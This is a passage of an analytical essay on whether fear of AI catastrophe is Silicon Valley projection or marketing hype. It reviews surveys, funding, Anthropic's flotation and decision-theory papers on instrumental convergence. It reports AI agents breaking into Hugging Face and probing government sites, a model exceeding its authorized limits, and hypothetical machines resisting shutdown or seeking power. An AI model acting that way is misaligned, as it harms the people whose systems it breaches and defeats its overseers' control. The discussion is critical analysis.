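| Chance of fear if the danger is real | Chance of fear if it is not | Chance of danger, given the fear |
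|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 45% | 90% | 5% |

Suppose a reader raised the figure from 10 to 25 per cent because technologists were worried, then became convinced that they were merely projecting. The reader should go back to 10 per cent, not to zero, because the original 10 per cent came from somewhere else, such as the reader's own view of the arguments. If projection explains only part of the fear, as in the second row, the technologists' testimony is still some evidence of danger. The fear would count against the danger, as in the last row, only if technologists were more likely to worry when there was no danger than when there was, and Chiang gives no reason to expect that.

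The number of frightened people matters only if they reached their views separately. Suppose a second group is also three times more likely to be afraid when the danger is real. If its members judged independently, the probability of danger rises from 25 to 50 per cent, but it stays at 25 if they simply adopted the first group's opinion. Chatbots are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a question from a survey of AI researchers. Models learn from text in which such surveys are widely discussed, and could repeat a published figure whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

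Nobody can measure the percentages in the table. But the history of the fear and the range of people who now share it can help us judge whether it would have arisen even if there were no danger, and how many of those people came to it independently.

### Before Silicon Valley

Alexander denies that the fear started in Silicon Valley. He credits Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, and says that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. He could have gone back to 1863, when Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Butler suggested that machines were evolving and that people would one day be to them what horses and dogs are to people, and he called for every machine to be destroyed. He was a satirist and may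 not have meant it, but he developed the idea in *Erewhon*, the novel that Turing later cited.

Norbert Wiener came close to the modern idea of alignment in a 1960 article for *Science*. He warned that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Five years later I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine than itself, and so on. Good thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he added the condition that the machine remain controllable.

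Like Turing, these three men wrote too early to have got the idea from Silicon Valley startups. Wiener's fear is especially hard to explain as unconscious projection, because he openly compared machines with corporations and feared both.

The early history weakens a claim about who invented the fear more than a claim about why it spread, because an idea can remain in old books for a century before people with money and a particular outlook take it up.

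### Money from technology fortunes

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was giving money to Yudkowsky's organization, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by 2006, years before Hawking's best-known warnings. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial, and he helped found OpenAI later that year. Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the main funders of Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer. It has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety and has also made grants to AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys on the subject.

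Alexander is therefore right about who worked out the theory but too quick to say that the tech community "got interested later". Bostrom and Yudkowsky also both took part in the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and the extropians' institute was in California. Technology fortunes paid for many of the organizations that turned a philosophers' worry into a profession, and they still pay for some of the evidence about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed think the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe is at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

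This is the critics' best historical evidence. It gives them a reason to raise the middle column of the table, because rich patrons could have made the fear prominent even if it had no basis. But people also give money to causes because they already believe in them, for good or bad reasons. The donations do not show how Moskovitz came to his views or whether projection was involved.

### Who holds the fear now

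The people who work full time on AI risk still form a small circle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a group of non-profits that has nearly monopolized the term "AI safety". Two of the alarmed researchers it quotes, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. People who share employers, friends and a reading list don't form their views independently, so five warnings from them should persuade a reader much less than five warnings from people who don't know each other.

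Researchers' opinions also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. We should expect roughly this difference if Silicon Valley's culture produces the fear, but also if company staff know more about unreleased systems, or if people who expect explosive growth apply for jobs at those companies. Interviews with 25 people cannot separate these explanations.

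Silicon Valley's culture doesn't explain well why some of the most prominent people worried about AI are worried. Yoshua Bengio has spent most of his career at the University of Montreal. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google, but he was a professor in Toronto for decades. Both became much more alarmed after AI improved faster than they had expected. "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries," Bengio said in a talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and added that it might take only a few years. Because their fear grew as AI improved, it can't come only from their character. It may still be mistaken. Hinton defended putting the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent, but he also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

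Hinton, Bengio and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number. The professors' pessimism is unlikely to come from experience of running a dominant Silicon Valley company.

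### What AI researchers answer in surveys

Surveys also cover researchers who are not famous. Since 2016, AI Impacts has polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 took part in its 2023 survey. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 replies. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

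The survey drew two main objections, to its questions and to its sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly gave people different versions of the extinction question, and that the median answer to each of the three versions was 5 or 10 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but it does not answer Dietterich's complaint that asking about extinction at all makes it seem a real possibility. It also does not show what people who declined for his reason think.

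In September 2026 AI Impacts published its next survey, carried out in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, describes the method and results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across the three versions of the question combined, with 1,489 answers, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

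With a response rate this low, the results depend heavily on who chose to reply. People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent to a similar question, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. If the AI Impacts sample were skewed in the same direction, its figures would be too high. In the worst case, if nobody who ignored the invitation shared the worry, the people known to give at least 10 per cent would make up only about 4 per cent of the addresses contacted. Such an extreme bias is unlikely. The respondents also do not seem to be mostly doomers, since 34 per cent said that faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, the same share as chose slower progress.

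The answers also depend heavily on wording. The same respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. The definitions differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 56 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting this kind of AI, because it has not arrived. A researcher who can build a good image classifier may have no special skill at estimating the odds of extinction.

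Another survey suggests much less worry. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that most do not seem troubled by existential risk. Only 3 per cent named it as their main concern when they could answer in their own words, according to Portfolio. Both results can be right, because someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance when asked and think about other things the rest of the time. But 10 per cent is a very large chance of extinction, and people who firmly believed it might be expected to mention it. Some of the AI Impacts respondents may have given a number just because the survey asked for one.

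People who quote the surveys often leave out half of the question. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all", but the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Hinton, by contrast, gave a 10 per cent chance that everyone would die within a decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a third 10 per cent estimate, from more than 270 experts, for harm that causes more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards. Such a disaster would leave nearly all of humanity alive.

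The AI Impacts surveys count against the idea that only Silicon Valley's capitalists are afraid. Their respondents had published academic papers, and AI Impacts thinks the surveys probably under-represent staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. But these respondents read the same news as everyone else. Between 2023 and the end of 2024, AI systems became more capable and people talked more about extinction, and either change could have moved the median answer from 5 to 10 per cent.

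## Cory Doctorow's charge that AI doom is hype

Some of the people who talked about extinction in 2023 and 2024 were selling AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chiang thought in 2017 that doomsayers such as Musk were probably sincere, but Doctorow is far more suspicious. In his June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he calls catastrophic AI risk "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes and disputes this line.

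### How a warning can work as an advertisement

The charge of hype starts from the idea that a product capable of wiping out humanity must be very powerful. A machine that could outwit governments and armies could presumably also do office work such as processing invoices. A company's warning about its next AI system therefore also advertises it. An investor can infer a huge market from the warning, and a defence minister can infer a weapon that rival countries may get first.

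Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, named a related habit "criti-hype" in 2021. He criticized writers who take "press releases from startups" and cover them "with hellscapes". A critic who writes that AI will soon make every lawyer redundant and ruin the middle class accepts the company's claims about its product and objects only to the consequences. The company gets free publicity, even if nobody lies.

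In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Reporters described the affair as a battle between effective altruists, who feared AI, and "effective accelerationists", who wanted more of it faster. Molly White, a software engineer known for chronicling cryptocurrency's failures, argued in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the two camps have a great deal in common, since both assume that superintelligence is imminent. People who expect AI either to kill them or to cure every disease give less attention to the underpaid workers and artists it is already harming, which White calls "incredibly convenient" for those who profit from AI. She adds that Silicon Valley's philosophies tend to suit people who are getting very rich, though she allows that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly.

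Doctorow built on both writers that month in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*. He wrote that the "AI safety" crowd makes a "self-serving marketing claim" that its software is about to become self-aware and is therefore a good investment and a good product. Both camps, he added, plan to make money by selling AI tools to corporations. That is true of Altman but not of Yudkowsky, who has no AI product and wants the research to stop, so the charge fits the companies much better than the movement Doctorow names. Doctorow accepts that the software can be useful, and in the same post he praised a small non-profit for using a language model to extract the names and roles of police officers from wrongful-conviction files in New Orleans.

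Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who co-host a podcast on AI hype, made this case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "AI" as a marketing term for a mixed collection of automation products, and doomers and boosters as holding two versions of the same position. In the slides for a lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), Bender lists ways in which developing and selling AI dehumanizes people, including the comparison of minds to computers and the "ghost work" of badly paid people behind the scenes. She objects both to predictions that a program will outthink humanity and to advertisements for digital colleagues because both rely on that comparison.

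### The reverse centaur

Doctorow's book is mostly about work. He takes the term "centaur" from automation theory, where it means a person with a machine to help them. He told Lacy in *Cory Doctorow*, an interview for the British magazine Red Pepper, that anyone who chooses to use a spell checker or a bicycle is a centaur. A reverse centaur is a person whose job is to help the machine. His example in Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026) is an Amazon driver under constant watch by AI cameras, who has in effect become an accessory to the delivery van. Another is the junior employee whom a firm hires mainly to take the blame when its AI system makes a mistake. The same software could make someone either a centaur or a reverse centaur, depending on who decides how to use it. Doctorow therefore advises readers to switch "from fighting technologies to fighting bosses", a line quoted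 in Pennisi's *Errors, Not Hallucinations* (2026).

Doctorow thinks AI companies are really selling the dismissal of workers. In a December 2025 lecture, which Willison (2025) excerpts, he said they promise investors that an employer will fire someone, keep half of the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. On a salary of $80,000, each would gain $40,000 a year. Doctorow doesn't believe the software can do the work, but he thinks AI companies can sell it anyway. Wilkins, in *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*, quotes his remark that an AI salesman can convince your boss to replace you with an AI "that can't do your job". Some vendors do advertise AI as a replacement for workers. Jacobin's introduction to *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* mentions billboards in San Francisco that tell employers to stop hiring humans.

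Doctorow also gives a financial reason why technology companies need a promise this large. A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, he told Salon, so investors pay much more for a company they expect to grow. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year from a company that pays out all its profit, and they expect that profit to grow by 8 per cent a year for ever, the shares are worth next year's profit divided by 0.10 minus 0.08, or 50 times that profit. If they expect growth of only 2 per cent, the shares are worth 12.5 times next year's profit. A company that has sold to nearly everyone it can reach may therefore lose three-quarters of its value while its profits are still rising, which gives executives who own a lot of its shares good reason to find a new story about growth. The book's example is General Motors and its driverless-car business, Cruise, whose cars needed help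 from remote staff. Doctorow describes Cruise as a gamble that investors would start to value an old carmaker as a technology company.

AI doom is an extreme version of such a story, because a technology that might end the world will presumably keep improving, and a company that ignores it will be left behind. But an employer who wants to replace staff needs an obedient machine, so a warning that the machine may deceive its owner and resist being switched off is a reason not to buy it. The warning is good advertising only for a company that can also persuade customers that its own product is under control. Anthropic comes closest to this. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can control and understand.

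### What the charge of hype could mean

Critics who call AI doom hype sometimes mean that companies issue the warnings to sell their products. A memo proposing to use fear in a sales campaign would be good evidence of that, as would testimony from former staff that nobody at the top took the danger seriously. Lawsuits against tobacco companies turned up internal papers showing that the companies knew about harm they publicly denied. Critics of AI doom have not produced papers showing the reverse, that a company privately dismissed a danger it was proclaiming.

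Others mean only that the warnings help AI companies, whatever anyone intends. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* takes this view of the warning Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic. The columnist gives him the benefit of the doubt, but adds that breathless talk of doom tends to inflate the claims of companies with AI to sell. Supporting this view would require evidence that investors, customers or governments gave the companies more than they would have without the warnings.

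Doctorow also uses "hype" to mean that the warnings credit AI products with abilities they lack. He compares hoping to get superintelligence from language models to breeding faster horses in the hope of getting a locomotive. Only tests of the products can settle whether they lack those abilities. This is the only meaning of "hype" that would make AI doom less likely, since a company could cynically advertise a real danger.

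Doctorow is less definite about intent than the phrase "cynical marketing ploy" suggests. He told Salon that successful technology companies either lie about what they will do next or say what they believe are "premature truths". In a later interview, summarized in Portfolio's *Kipukkadás előtt az AI-lufi?* (2026), he divided the people who finance AI into two groups. Some, he said, have lost touch with reality because of their wealth and would prefer a world without people that they could run by statistics. The rest are cynics who have noticed how easy it is to sell managers a tool for getting rid of experts who keep contradicting them. The first group resembles the technologists Chiang described in 2017. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that technology companies now seem to believe the myth of their own genius, which would make their warnings sincere as well as self-serving.

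### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic is a good test of these claims because people worried about AI safety founded it and it has since raised enormous sums. In December 2025 it was seeking money at a valuation of $300 billion. By the end of May 2026 it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the largest flotation on record. The opening price valued it at about $2 trillion.

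Years of warnings clearly did not frighten investors away from Anthropic. However, Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the company's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026. Investors would have paid a great deal for this thirteenfold growth even if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction.

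In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote about both his fear of AI and the money being invested in it. He compared AI developers to workers in a hammer factory who one day meet a hammer that announces what it is. He also wrote that the leading companies, expecting further progress, were spending tens of billions of dollars that year and would spend hundreds of billions the next. The essay fits Doctorow's charge well, but the combination of fear and investment is not evidence that the fear is an act, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason both to fear it and to invest in it.

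In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It devoted 93 of the document's 335 pages to risks of all kinds, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had earlier devoted 38 pages out of more than 250 to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, who studies flotations at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. American law requires them to disclose significant ones, and a company that kept quiet could face shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic's warning looks like a sales pitch, but it may therefore be a routine legal precaution. The writer Masayuki Hatta, quoted by the Japanese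 columnist yomoyomo (2026), concludes that because disclosure protects the company, the warning does not prove that Anthropic takes safety seriously either.

A better test is how Anthropic described the danger when it was trying to sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and always in the passive voice, and that the company wants to sound as normal as possible while "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mowshowitz worries about extinction and may be quick to notice understatement, but the founders' letter to investors supports his reading. The founders write that anything as powerful as AI can be used for ill, then present Anthropic as a company founded to help the world avoid the dangers. They were selling their own trustworthiness and made little use of fear of extinction, which would be surprising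 if that fear sold shares.

The warnings may have deterred some investors. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise the more immediate question of whether the company can keep growing, and that small investors had "every reason to question that path". The IPO's success suggests that most investors were not deterred, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

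Critics can also point to Anthropic's spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, and a draft of the prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. Safety research also needs expensive staff, which the 6 per cent leaves out, but that is still a small share for a company that tells investors its technology might threaten humanity.

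### Governments and competitors

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the warnings greatly helped the companies in Washington. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he accepts that most doomers meant well, but argues that by insisting language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He sees the result in a dispute earlier in 2026, when Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned instead to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and fears that people will have stopped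 listening by the time real AGI arrives.

His account is plausible, but he does not compare what happened with what would have happened if the doomers had kept quiet. ChatGPT gained a huge number of users because people liked using it, and rivalry with China would have interested the Pentagon in AI anyway. The dispute is also poor evidence that talk of doom helps sales, since the company that talks most about the danger lost out to a competitor.

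Companies might also gain from rules that burden their competitors. yomoyomo suspects that Amodei, who called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, wants regulation to keep newcomers out, and that the other company heads who quickly agreed with him are forming something like an American cartel. Suppose new safety rules cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic took in more than $30 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would spend less than 0.2% of its revenue on the rules, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

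A slowdown, by contrast, holds back the leading companies and lets those behind catch up, unless everyone has to slow down together. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A cartel would insist on that condition, but so would a company that sincerely feared the technology and thought that stopping alone would give the lead to someone more reckless. Even yomoyomo concedes that these executives' alarm was not strange after a summer in which their systems had repeatedly broken into other people's computers.

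On the day of the flotation, Amodei seemed to promise more. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Outsiders can check this if the company ever has to choose between delaying a profitable model and keeping up with a competitor.

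### Warnings that cost money

People who lose money by giving a warning are unlikely to be giving it for profit. When Coxon resigned, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, about two months before Anthropic floated, so he gave up shares. This is strong evidence that he meant what he said. He also said that the people building AI, whom he had worked beside at two companies, earnestly believe it could kill everyone. His sacrifice is weaker evidence that the executives believe this, and no evidence about whether he is right.

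OpenAI's losses are harder to interpret. In July 2026 a swarm of its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported another pause after OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had also signalled that OpenAI would delay its own flotation amid the safety risks. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's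 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace".

A cynic could answer that holding a product back also advertises it. In April Anthropic had delayed the general release of its model Mythos because it was skilled at hacking, and gave selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, early access so that they could prepare defences. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* takes this as a sign of real worry, but calling a model too powerful to sell is also a boast. The cynic's argument is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose reported fault was disobedience, because no employer wants a disobedient replacement for its staff.

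OpenAI may have acted out of self-protection instead. Advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, and a company's own past warnings could help prove that it knew. Fear of lawsuits or regulators might make a company pause even if nobody there believed AI would cause human extinction. But the company would then be responding to actual misbehaviour by its software, and marketing would still be a poor explanation for the pause.

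Mark Zuckerberg's position is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole industry sells fear. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta would also gain from making its AI look powerful, yet he did not join the call for a slowdown. Chiang made the same observation about Zuckerberg in 2017. Anthropic could still be selling fear, because its reputation for caution means it has more to gain than Meta from talk of danger.

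Doctorow's view of the pauses is unclear. The Portfolio interview appeared in mid-September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. In it he described some financiers as deluded and others as cynical, but neither group has an obvious reason to keep its best model off the market.

### The crash that Doctorow expects

If AI companies are selling a promise they can't keep, investors will eventually find out. Doctorow called AI a bubble in December 2023, in a Locus column, *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*. In 2025 he agreed with a student who asked whether a third of the stock market was tied up in seven AI companies with "no way to become profitable". In a later Guardian essay, *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, he wrote that most of today's models would disappear when investment stopped, because the data centres would cost too much to run. He also accused the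 seven companies of endlessly passing around "the same $100bn IOU". In the summer of 2026 he told Salon that the bubble had doubled in a year, from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion, and that it would be better to burst it soon than to let it double again.

Doctorow gives no date for the crash he predicts, so its absence by late November 2026 does not refute him. Company accounts and business surveys are more informative. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's latest figures, and Axios has reported an estimate for OpenAI from unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware has added up the spending plans of four of the largest technology companies, and McKinsey has surveyed businesses that use AI. American rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the interim ones.

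| Measure | Latest figure | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Los Angeles Times | Annual accounts, audit required |
| Anthropic's operating loss, 2025 | $8 billion | Los Angeles Times | Annual accounts, audit required |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | The Tech Portal | Interim, no audit required |
| Anthropic's operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $974 million | The Tech Portal | Interim, no audit required |
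| Anthropic's operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | The Tech Portal | Interim, no audit required |
| OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Axios | Unaudited and unconfirmed |
| Planned 2026 investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion, up 77 per cent | Tom's Hardware | Company plans |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 40 per cent, up from 27 | McKinsey | Survey answers |
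| Companies reporting any effect of AI on profit | 37 per cent, unchanged | McKinsey | Survey answers |

Later results have weakened the claim that there is "no way to become profitable." Anthropic made an operating profit in one quarter of 2026 and a fairly small operating loss in the next. Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months is mostly an accounting entry. The company had borrowed through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and when the shares became more valuable, it had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

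Anthropic's obligations support Doctorow's charge better. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The $69.8 billion due within 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, and it doesn't include staff pay. The company therefore has to keep growing or keep finding investors. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts.

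The remark about the IOU also holds up. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and three other technology companies invested $26 billion in Anthropic alongside its IPO, and several of them sell the chips or computing power that AI companies buy. Amazon owns a stake worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. When a company's suppliers are also its investors, some of their investment comes back to them as sales, and a loss of confidence in one company could hurt them all.

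The adoption figures are mixed. Doctorow said in 2025 that AI experiments were failing at 95 per cent of the companies that tried them. Respondents to McKinsey's survey are more positive, but the share who see any effect on profit has not risen, even though many more large companies are expanding their use of agents. Doctorow would not trust the survey anyway, since he accused AI companies of manipulating statistics to exaggerate adoption in a May 2026 post, *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*. Revenue in a prospectus is harder to exaggerate, because executives who misstate it risk prosecution. It shows that customers are paying, though some of them may be like the bosses Doctorow describes, who believed an AI salesman's claims.

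Even a spectacular crash would be little evidence for or against AI doom. The review on the Effective Altruism Forum cites the dot-com crash, which ruined many internet companies, though the internet kept growing for decades. Doctorow himself expects small open-source models to survive as ordinary tools. A crash would deprive the largest developers of money and probably delay any system powerful enough to satisfy Carlsmith's first premise, but it would not show that such a system would be safe once somebody could afford to build it.

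## What the critics say about the machines themselves

Neither a market crash nor proof that everyone who warned about AI was insincere could show whether a very capable AI system would be safe. But Chiang and Doctorow have also made claims about the machines themselves, and if any of these is right, at least one of Carlsmith's premises is weaker than it looks.

### Could a superintelligence take any form?

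Instrumental convergence is the usual reply to Chiang's claim that a superintelligence could just as well be a genie or a mathematician as a conqueror. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this reply with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how strongly Sia wants it, then works out what a perfectly rational Sia would probably do. When Sia makes only one choice, between two acts, its desires are equally likely to favour either. If the choice is between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, we have no reason to expect one more than the other.

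But when one decision leads to others, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of four others. Today's prize has a one-in-five chance of being the one Sia wants most, so Sia will wait four times out of five. Gallow also finds that Sia will often keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it take the first prize. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes. If the random draw treats all three alike, there is a two-in-three chance that Sia's current favourite is one of those two. Sia is also somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

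Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence, the other means on Bostrom's list. Even an agent that prefers having choices may still risk its life. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, a Sia with random desires will probably play. He concludes that instrumental convergence is "mostly false", though with some grains of truth, and that learning what future AI systems will want requires careful empirical work.

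This gives Chiang some support. If we know nothing about a machine's goals, we can predict less about its conduct than Bostrom supposed. But Gallow's calculation assumes that knowing how much Sia wants one possible world tells us nothing about how much it wants any other, and ordinary goals are more orderly than that. A machine that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them about as much as a world with a million and one, and a machine that wants to prove theorems will prefer most worlds in which it has more computers. If the goals of real AI systems are similarly orderly, resources will help with many more of them than they would if the goals were random.

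Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. He too draws an agent's goals at random, and he assumes that it picks the option with the best average result, weighted by probability. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for nearly any goal. But he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give, and in those cases instrumental convergence can't be used to predict what the agent will choose. Someone choosing between a newspaper and a gold mine, for example, can't say which would give them more power without knowing what they want to do with it.

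Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it wants, whatever that is. This matters for Chiang's objection, because a superintelligence strong enough to conquer the world is the kind of agent whose behaviour the thesis predicts best. But Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe. He thinks it is unclear whether engineers will find it hard to remove an unwanted tendency from an AI system before they release it.

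An AI system could also want power without being willing to do anything to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. But states also fear retaliation, and a machine much stronger than its rivals would have less reason to fear it.

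Chiang is right that "superintelligence" is a loose word, but Carlsmith's first premise doesn't depend on it. The premise lists abilities, such as strategy and persuasion, that people can test one at a time. Uncertainty about a machine's goals also doesn't make all the possibilities equally likely, let alone equally harmless. Not knowing the goals is a reason for caution, even if there is no reason to assume they are harmful.

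### Would a clever enough machine think again?

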